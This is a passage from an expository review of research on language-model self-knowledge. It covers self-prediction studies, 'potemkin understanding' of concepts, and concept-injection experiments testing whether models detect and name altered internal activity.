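If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game, it scores 30 ÷ 80, or about 0.38. A model that could always identify its earlier answer would score 1. The best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

A model could raise its score by guessing, by picking an option it rates as implausible, or by making its choices noisier. Ackerman checked for all of these in the twelve models that supplied token probabilities. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini raised their scores on both sets of questions in a way that none of these strategies explained. When these models switched, they tended to choose the option they had ranked second.

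That pattern fits self-prediction, but it also fits the simpler rule "choose the second-best answer". A model following this rule needs to know which answer looks best, which is a fact about the question, but it need not represent that answer as the one it gave. The Delegate Game leaves a similar doubt, because entropy reflects how strongly the evidence favors one option, and the animal studies showed that animals can decline at the right times using only evidence about the question.

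### Whether a model predicts itself better than another model can

If a model's predictions about itself come only from the question, another capable model should be able to make them just as well. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward* by asking models to predict properties of their own answers. For example, a model might continue the words "Early in 1931, the" with "Kingdom of Nejd". In a separate conversation, it has to predict the second character of its continuation, "i", without writing the continuation first.

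Before they were trained to predict themselves, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to that type of question. Binder's group then trained them on 30,000 examples of their own behavior and tested them on kinds of prompts that were not in those examples. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers also trained Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict itself, and trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behavior. Llama predicted its own behavior better than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points, even though GPT-4o is the more capable model. Other pairs of models gave similar results.

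In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues took a model that had learned to predict itself and changed its behavior by training it on another model's answers. Its predictions changed along with its behavior, although it had not been trained to predict the new behavior. They suggest that a model may simulate itself, computing its answer internally and then reporting the property it was asked about. However, models could not predict features of longer outputs such as stories, and training them to predict themselves did not improve their performance on related tests of self-awareness.

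Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways besides which one is predicting which. If a woman's account of her own tastes fits her identical twin equally well, it need not draw on anything only she could detect. A fair test of a model's self-knowledge therefore needs to compare it with a very similar model.

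They used 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some were close relatives, including versions of one model that differed only in the random numbers from which training began. In the first experiment, the models compared pairs of sentences that differ in grammar, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". The researchers measured each model's preference directly from the probabilities it gave the two sentences, S₁ and S₂:

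direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

They also asked the model, with eight prompts, which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favored each reply. If a model draws on its own knowledge when it answers, its replies should match its own direct preferences better than those of a nearly identical model.

Song and colleagues found that a model's replies matched a near-identical model's direct preferences about as well as its own. Both replies and direct preferences usually identified the grammatical sentence, but on the 294 sentence pairs that divided the models most, a model's replies and its own preferences correlated at no more than 0.25. Replies matched the preferences of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, and after the researchers controlled for similarity, a model's replies matched its own preferences no better than another model's. A second experiment,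 in which models chose the likelier next word in Wikipedia articles, recent news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words, gave the same result.

Song and colleagues treat grammar questions as a test of introspection because linguists use them that way with people. But "Which is the better English sentence?" is a question about English. A model that answers from what grammar books say answers it properly, even if its own habits differ, just as a speaker who says "less people" may correctly report that the standard form is "fewer people". The experiment shows that a model's accurate judgments about language need not come from the knowledge it uses to produce language. It is less clear that the models failed at introspection, since nobody asked them to predict their own probabilities.

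Both studies may be right, since Binder's models were trained to predict themselves and Song's were not. Song and colleagues also allow that larger commercial models might do better. Binder's experiment with changed behavior partly answers the objection about similarity, because it compares a model with its own earlier version, which is very similar to it. Even so, a model could predict what it will answer without understanding the answer. For example, it doesn't need to understand Arabian history to correctly predict an "i" in its answer.

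### Defining a concept and failing to use it

Examiners usually accept a good definition as a sign of understanding. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why this works for people. Someone who wrongly believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one. People misunderstand concepts in a fairly small number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule them all out.

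The paper calls such a set of questions a keystone. Let an interpretation f be a rule that sorts examples into correct and incorrect uses of a concept, let f* be the right interpretation, and let F be the set of interpretations that people actually have. A set of questions S is a keystone if

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S implies f = f*, for any f in F

and no smaller set would do. Nothing guarantees that this holds for interpretations outside F. A language model might answer every question in S correctly and still go wrong elsewhere, in a way no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the Russian legend.

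"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports a test of whether seven models could use concepts they had defined correctly. The 32 concepts came from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the models' definitions were correct. After defining a concept correctly, a model had to say whether something was an instance of it, produce an instance that met certain conditions, or edit an example so that it became or stopped being one. The models got about 40% of the production and editing tasks wrong. They got about 27.5% of the classification questions wrong, which the paper gives as a failure rate of 0.55 because its scale sets random guessing, which gets half of these questions wrong, at 1.

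In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme. It then correctly said, when asked, that the words didn't rhyme. A person who could explain the scheme and notice the mistake would normally have chosen another word.

In an opposite case, a model wrote a correct answer and then rejected it when grading it in a separate conversation. The model had correctly answered a question about second cousins, and the researchers had it write and answer a related one. It described someone at a family reunion saying, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers," and concluded that the two relatives are third cousins. This is correct because the brothers' children are first cousins, their grandchildren are second cousins, and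 their great-grandchildren, the two relatives in the example, are third cousins.

An earlier paper, *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), proposed that models' ability to generate may not depend on a matching ability to understand, although in people it seems to. Experiments with language and images supported the idea, though the results varied with the task. The cousins example fits this proposal, since the model produced an answer that it could not evaluate, but in the rhyme example its evaluation was better than what it produced. Kadavath and colleagues also found that larger models were better at judging their own answers, and took this as a sign that checking was improving faster than answering. So there is probably no general rule about which ability comes first in a model. Either can be stronger than the other, which is not what teachers expect from a student.

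### How much the failures show

Mancoridis and colleagues consider two objections to their test. The first is that defining a concept correctly is too weak a sign of understanding it, since few teachers would credit a student with understanding the quadratic formula before seeing her apply it. They therefore also required correct answers to several classification questions, and found that models meeting this requirement were only modestly more likely to succeed later. The second objection is that people might fail the tasks too. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but a comparison with people who had taken the whole test would be more convincing.

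A comparison with people would matter most for the psychological biases. Models had to classify posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioral scientists supplied the correct labels. Many people can define the sunk cost fallacy but still miss it in a stranger's account of an argument. The claim that no human would combine right and wrong answers in these ways is therefore plausible for the rhyme example but much less so for the forum posts.

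Some failures may also come from how a model receives text rather than from a faulty concept. Keller and Eisenmann explain that a typical model receives the word "unhappiness" as three tokens, "un", "h" and "appiness", each converted to a number. It has no direct access to sounds or syllables, so poems are an awkward test for it. A deaf poet might understand what a rhyme is and still choose a bad one. Lack of access to sound would not explain mistakes about game theory.

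The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so its error rates may overstate those of current models. A few of the models were trained to reason before answering, and their results suggest how error rates may be changing. To measure self-contradiction, the researchers had a model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it separately whether the result was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, while the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did so in only 2% and 1.5%. In another test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them correctly or slightly wrongly as instructed, and graded the answers. DeepSeek-R1's grade differed from the expected one in 25% of cases, and o3-mini's in 33%. Reasoning had made these models far more consistent about simple examples, but they were still not reliable.

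Mancoridis and colleagues call the rates from this last test a lower bound on potemkins, because a grader that misses a wrong answer adds nothing to the count. But the test may also overcount. If a model tries to write a slightly wrong answer and accidentally writes a correct one, the test records a failure when the grader correctly approves it.

### Whether better self-evaluation goes with better use of concepts

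The self-contradiction score may look like a measure of self-evaluation, but it mixes good judgments with bad ones. Suppose a model has to write a haiku and then say whether it is one:

| What the model wrote | Its later judgment | Counts as a contradiction | Judgment is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A haiku | "This is a haiku" | No | Yes |
| A haiku | "This is not a haiku" | Yes | No |
| Not a haiku | "This is not a haiku" | Yes | Yes |
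| Not a haiku | "This is a haiku" | No | No |

A model that writes bad haikus and recognizes that they are bad gets a poor score, even though it judges its own work perfectly. If a model consistently believes that haikus have lines of five, eight and five syllables, it gets a perfect score despite always misjudging what it writes.

With that caution, the published figures allow a rough comparison for the seven models that took both tests. The error rates here are averages over classifying, producing and editing, with the scaling removed:

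| Model | Errors in using concepts | Self-contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 36% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 49% | 6.5% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o used concepts best but contradicted themselves most. The correlation between the columns is about −0.64, the opposite of what one would expect if consistency about one's own work were a sign of understanding. But it depends entirely on these two models and is close to zero among the other five. Seven models are too few to establish a relationship in either direction, and these figures don't support the idea that self-consistent models understand more.

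Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure whether a model's confidence tracks its ability to use a concept, and Ackerman measured confidence but did not test whether models could use concepts. The closest evidence is about general ability. Liu and colleagues report, from limited data, that larger models tend to have better metacognition. They also cite evidence that making a model better at verifying answers improves its reasoning. But Hwang and colleagues found no correlation between models' reasoning ability and how well they judge the difficulty of reading tasks. Sha and colleagues found that long reasoning improved models' answers but made their confidence a worse predictor of their errors, although they tested only problems that involve manipulating digits.

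Researchers could measure the relationship directly by testing models on concepts the way psychologists test people on texts. A model would define each of the 32 concepts, predict how many of ten new examples it would classify correctly, and then classify them. Gamma would measure how well its predictions distinguish the concepts it can use from those it can only define. Comparing many models would show whether those with a higher gamma also make fewer mistakes. The predictions would have to be more accurate than those of a closely related model that saw the same definitions. Otherwise, they might reflect only which concepts are hard for models in general.

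## Whether language models detect their own internal states

Researchers can test whether a model detects its own internal states by changing its internal activity, keeping the text it reads the same, and asking it whether it detects a change. Someone who saw only the text could only guess.

### Information that an outsider lacks

Privileged access means having information about oneself that outsiders could not get as easily. It is hard to define for a computer program, because anyone with a copy can inspect every number in it. In 2025 Siyuan Song, Harvey Lederman, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald proposed a definition. As Singh and colleagues summarize it, a system shows introspection only if it reports on itself more reliably than a third party could by any process that uses the same amount of computation or less.

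Suppose a model predicts its own answers correctly 80% of the time. This shows privileged access if no outsider using the same amount of computation gets more than 60% right, but not if another model of the same size does equally well from the questions alone. An outsider who spent a month analyzing the model's internal activity might reach 95%, but this wouldn't count against the model, because the analysis would use far more computation.

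Singh's team found that two earlier experiments failed to show privileged access. In one, Li Ji-An and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B short accounts of actions, such as a parent telling a crying baby that they love her or hate her. They sorted the accounts into two groups according to the model's internal activity, showed the model some of the sorted accounts, and had it predict the group for new ones. It did well, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its own activity. But Singh's team found that in some versions of the task, a simple classifier given only the words did at least as well. In the other versions, the groups largely matched the difference between right and wrong actions. When Singh's team broke this match by scrambling the moral labels behind the groups, the model did little better than it would have by always naming the larger group.

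The other experiment was the test of belief-guided agency, based on one of the indicators of consciousness. A model had to predict how strongly its stored knowledge (for example, that the capital of France is Paris) or a contradictory passage (that it is Rome) influenced its internal activity. A classifier that saw only the names in the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome", matched or beat the models. For Llama 3 70B, the classifier picked the correct one of three levels for the influence of the stored belief 50% of the time, compared with 46% for the model itself. The models may therefore have been responding to how well known the two places are, rather than to a conflict between their beliefs.

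### How concept injection works

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested models on information that the text does not contain. His method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, concept injection, has four steps:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", record the activity in one layer just before it replies, and subtract the average activity for other words. The difference is the pattern for bread.
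2. Add this pattern to the same layer while the model processes a prompt that has nothing to do with bread.
3. In that prompt, explain that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's activity, then ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. Ask the same question without adding anything, and compare the answers.

If v is the pattern, h is the layer's activity and α is the strength of the injection, the altered activity is

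h′ = h + αv

Suppose a layer's activity consisted of three numbers instead of the thousands in a real model. If the activity is (2, 5, 1) for bread and averages (2, 1, 3) for other words, the pattern for bread is the difference, (0, 4, −2). Injecting it at strength 2 adds twice that pattern to the activity during the unrelated prompt, changing (1, 0, 2) to (1, 8, −2).

Lindsey gives four criteria that a model's description of its own state must meet to count as introspective awareness:

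| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | A model claims knowledge it doesn't have |
| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different description | A model calls itself a language model only because its training taught it to |
| Internality | The model doesn't infer the state from its own earlier output | A model rereads its last few sentences and concludes that it is obsessed with bread |
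| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state before putting it into words | An injection makes a model finish the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love" |

Injection tests grounding directly, because the experimenter decides what state the model is in. To test internality, Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept. He did not demonstrate the fourth criterion directly, but he argues that the model's answer to a yes-or-no question provides indirect evidence for it. The pattern for "love" makes the word "love" more likely, but it doesn't obviously make "yes" more likely.

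Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models tested, noticed and named the injected concept on about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best strength and at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the ordinary Claude models claimed to detect one. Both of the best models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The models often missed weak injections, while strong ones dominated their replies. For example, a model injected with the pattern for "dust" described a faint speck of dust. Another model denied detecting anything, then mentioned the injected concept by adding that the ocean remained calm. A third noticed the injection only after it had written the word "amphitheaters". When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, only 2 of its 50 replies suggested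 that it had noticed the concept.

Lindsey also tested whether models use their earlier states without being told to introspect. He inserted "bread" as the model's reply where it didn't belong, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 called the word an accident. When he also injected the activity pattern for "bread" before the reply, the model accepted the word as its own. The model apparently checks the word against its earlier activity, much as people check a slip of the tongue against what they were about to say. But it might only be judging whether "bread" fits what came before. The injection would make bread seem more relevant, so the model would not need to represent an intention to accept the word.

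### Noticing without naming

The largest replication distinguishes noticing an injection from naming the injected concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They varied the layer and strength of the injections and excluded incoherent replies.

| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
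|---|---|---|
| Highest detection rate at any layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Highest rate of correct naming at any layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| "Apple" as a share of wrong guesses | 74.8% | 21.3% |

Qwen's lack of false alarms in the control trials is reassuring, but there were only 30 trials. Even if its true false-alarm rate were nearly 10%, it would produce none in 30 trials about one time in twenty.

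"Apple" made up 3,542 of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses. Without an injected concept, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. The other wrong guesses also tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliably detecting what it is, then guess a typical word. They compare this with participants in Nisbett and Wilson's studies, who named plausible causes for choices they could not explain.

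Lederman and Mahowald say that if the models had some access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses would resemble it. But they told their grader to accept related words, such as "hamburger" for "food", which weakens this argument because the guesses marked wrong were then unrelated by definition. The low rate of correct naming is better evidence against such access, because it counts near misses as correct.

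Three further experiments support the separation between detection and naming. Putting the injected word in the model's own earlier reply improved naming more than detection at every layer. Stopping the injection before Qwen began to answer barely changed detection, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often after injections in the later layers. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its reply, while its correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Correct naming may therefore happen because the injection gradually pushes the model to talk about the concept. If so, it fails Lindsey's fourth criterion.

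An injection might also make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this with unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yeses. Lederman and Mahowald got a similar result with 20 questions, although Qwen began to claim a special interest in fruits 23% of the time. They then asked questions that closely resembled the real one but whose correct answer was still no. At one layer and strength, Qwen said 29% of the time that a researcher had given it the feeling of having hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, the models were as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that they had.

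These results show that much of the apparent detection at those layers came from a tendency to say yes to this kind of question. At the early layers that Lederman and Mahowald singled out, Qwen still said yes more often to the real question than to any of the false ones. In an earlier version of their paper, they took the gap between a model's reports about itself and its reports about another model as evidence of direct access to internal states rather than inference. They withdrew this interpretation after finding that the question about another model came in a much longer prompt. When they asked Qwen about itself in an equally long prompt, it also reported few injections. With a shorter question about another model, a gap remained at many layers, but they are now less confident about what it means.

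### Where the "no" comes from

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced what happens between the injection and the answer in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They found two groups of features, patterns of activity that they could measure and change separately. The first group, called gates, is active when nothing unusual is happening and pushes the model toward "no". The second group, the evidence carriers, comes earlier and contains hundreds of thousands of features. Each responds to changes in some direction, and some are specific to a subject, such as a feature for geological terms that responds when the injected concept is granite. Together, the evidence carriers suppress the gates, which allows the model to say "yes".

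When Macar's team returned the leading gates to their normal activity during injections, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave the gates the activity of an injected trial without injecting anything, the model claimed to detect an injection up to 25.1% of the time. The gates clearly contribute to detection but don't fully explain it. They matter less for naming the concept. To test naming separately, the team began the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought. The model then named the right concept 57.7% of the time with the gates suppressed and 46.2% with them returned to normal.

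The circuit responds to changes in many directions, and for some pairs of concepts it detects both a pattern and its opposite, so it does more than check whether activity exceeds a threshold. Before Google trained Gemma to act as an assistant, the model reported an injection on 42% of untouched trials and about 40% of injected ones, so its reports gave no information about whether an injection had occurred.

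Macar and colleagues tested OLMo, whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training, to find out which kind of training made the difference. The copy trained to imitate example replies reported injections more often on untouched trials than on injected ones. The next copy, also trained on pairs of replies in which one was preferred to the other, was the first to detect injections with almost no false alarms. When the team ran preference training themselves, the detection rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by 14 percentage points. This advantage disappeared when they shuffled the preferences. The replies had nothing to do with injections, and training on replies from any one subject area was enough to produce some effect.

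Preference training also seems to teach models to deny having internal states. When Macar's team removed the direction in Gemma's activity that makes it refuse requests, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. The altered model is still almost nine times as likely to report an injection when there is one as when there isn't, so its reports are good evidence. Other studies may therefore have found low rates partly because models were trained not to report what they detected.

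*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) avoids free-form answers and the graders they require. The researchers gave smaller versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma a list of ten labelled words and injected a pattern at one of the words or at none. The model had to reply immediately with that word's label or with "none". Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, the three models located 44% to 66% of the injections, while guessing among the positions would locate 10%. Random patterns of the same size gave results below chance, so the models were not just responding to the size of the disturbance.

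The study found two groups of attention heads, the components that carry information from one place in the text to another. The 32 "gate heads" affect whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router heads" affect which position it names. Zou and colleagues combined the gate heads' activity from an injection at one word with the router heads' activity from an injection at another. The models named the word from the router heads' injection on about 38% to 40% of trials and the word from the gate heads' injection on 3% to 5%.

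These figures probably overstate the models' ability, since the team kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. Llama was also unreliable when nothing had been changed, correctly answering "none" on only 13% of those trials when the digits were shuffled. Still, a similar arrangement appeared in three families of models, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of one of them. The finding also shows that a model can report where its activity has changed without relying on what the change means.

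### When the prompt suggests the concept

In Lindsey's experiment, a model that detected an injection would give the same answers as one that detected only that something was odd. To distinguish the two, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition. They told the model at the start of the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say somehow related to that concept. They did not change its internal activity, so the correct answer was that nothing had been injected.

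Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B did well on the original task, with many correct detections and few false alarms, but they also labelled many gaslight trials as injections. Singh's team then added a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the text. On this version, Llama performed near chance and chose injection too often, while Qwen3 32B tended to answer that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also did well on the original task and failed the three-answer version. Another Qwen model almost never reported anything in either version. The experiment could not include Claude because only Anthropic can alter its internal activity.

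Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting irregularity in general rather than injections in particular. This is fair, but it doesn't show that the models lack access to their own states, since a prompt about an obsession also changes a model's internal activity. Someone with a tune stuck in her head can be right that it is there and wrong about whether she heard it in a shop or remembered it. Singh's team accepts that a system could monitor the content of its states without knowing their source. They also accept that training could probably teach a model to tell injections from prompts, perhaps by recognizing a sign of each, so even passing their test would not prove second-order computation.

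Lindsey injected the concept of an unrelated word into Claude while it read a sentence. Claude could often name the word when asked what it was thinking about, and also copy the sentence correctly. This suggests that the injection doesn't just make the model misread the text. The result does not answer Singh's objection, because a model could copy a sentence correctly without knowing why an unrelated idea had come to mind.

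The gaslight result is relevant to one test of whether a state is about its supposed object. A representation with the content "someone has altered my activity" should respond when that is true, but not when something else is unusual. The gates respond to many kinds of injection, as such a representation should, but Singh's results give no reason to think that the models' reports are about injections in particular. The reports may instead mean something like "this is unusual", where "this" could be the model's state or the situation described in the prompt.

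### Whether the model retains the content

If models detected only that something was unusual, they would carry no information about which concept had caused it. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Latent Introspection*. They added a concept's pattern to Qwen2.5-Coder 32B while it processed a fixed first exchange, then removed the pattern before asking the model about it. Any information about the concept had to come from the intermediate results the model had stored from the first exchange.

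At first, the probability of answering "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the prompt included a document explaining how a language model could use its earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the probabilities rose to 0.8% and 39.9%. The researchers also estimated what word each layer would have produced if the model had stopped there. With an injection, the estimated probability of "yes" came close to 100% in some late layers, then fell sharply in the last two or three. A model's reply can therefore omit information that its earlier layers contain.

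The effect depends on the wording in ways that are hard to explain. When the model was asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, meaningless filler text worked better than the explanation, and the model was right 84% of the time. The explanation made Llama 3.3 70B much less accurate, because the model then claimed an injection on 97% of the trials that had none. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues admit that a model could also answer the question about salience from the effect of the concept itself, without noticing an injection.

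To test whether the model retained information about which concept had been injected, the researchers gave it a numbered list of nine concepts in random order and asked it to pick the injected one. They measured mutual information, or how much the model's answer reduced uncertainty about the injected concept. Perfect identification among nine equally likely concepts would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. With the best prompt, answers read from a late layer gave 1.66 bits, roughly as much as reliably narrowing nine options to three. The model almost always identified programming, and usually death and truth, but never cats or bread.

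The model had to answer with a number, so a tendency to say "death" cannot explain this. Detection must also have involved some content in the early processing, since the stored states must differ between concepts. But Lederman and Mahowald point out that the effects of an injection can persist without the model recognizing them as effects. Someone who has just seen a film about sharks may pick "shark" from a list of animals because sharks are still on her mind, without needing to think about her mind. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues agree that none of their results requires second-order monitoring. Detection was no better than chance with their best prompt for identifying the concept, so a model can carry the content without detecting the injection, as well as the reverse.

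Zou's team describes a July 2026 paper by Wes Gurnee and colleagues as characterizing which internal representations a model can put into words at all. Its title, *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*, links these representations to workspace theory, which explains consciousness in terms of information being widely available. If the states a model can report are also the ones it can use for many purposes, a report would be some evidence of flexible use, which is a large part of understanding. But the flexible use could explain the report, and representing the state as one's own would then add nothing.

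### From noticing a state to grasping it

A model's report that something has altered its activity would be equally correct whether the injected concept was bread or justice. By Shea's test, the report therefore isn't a metarepresentation, just as the remark that a price tag came from a dot-matrix printer isn't. A correct report that the injected concept was bread does depend on content, but models give such reports much less often, and the injection itself may cause them to name the right concept.

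Even a perfectly accurate report of an internal state would be weak evidence of understanding. Gemma detected the concept "trees" 97% of the time and "monuments" 0% of the time, but this is no reason to think it understands trees and not monuments. The Qwen model that could not identify bread on a list presumably knows as much about bread as similar models do. A model learns most of what it knows about the world before preference training, when its claims about injections are still uninformative, so any grasp of concepts it has by then does not depend on its ability to detect injected concepts.

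Injections are also unlike anything that happens to a model in ordinary use, so it would help to test reports about natural states. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trains models to make such reports. Some models contain many small networks called experts, and each layer uses a few of them for every word. Geiping asks a model which expert it used for a particular word in layer 17. Nobody can infer the answer from the text, but researchers can check it exactly. In one of the models, a guess would be right once in 256 tries. He reports that models can learn to answer such questions without any effect on their other capabilities. This self-knowledge is useful, but a model could know which expert it used for the word "haiku" without being able to write a haiku.

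To connect the detection of internal states with understanding, researchers would need to show that detecting a fault in a concept helps a model use that concept correctly. For example, they could alter the activity of a model that writes good haikus so that it starts to treat a haiku as a poem of five rhyming lines. The model might report a disturbance and then write a limerick if it detected only that something was abnormal. If it detected what had changed, it would describe the error in its concept of a haiku and go back to writing three lines.

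The researchers would then return the gates to their normal activity. If the model stopped correcting its poems but could still write good haikus without tampering, its self-monitoring would have been helping it use the concept. They would also have to repeat the test with mistakes models make on their own, such as the failed rhyme in GPT-4o's poem, and rule out the possibility that any warning in the prompt would help as much. If the corrections continued with the gates restored, the model was probably checking its poems rather than its own states.
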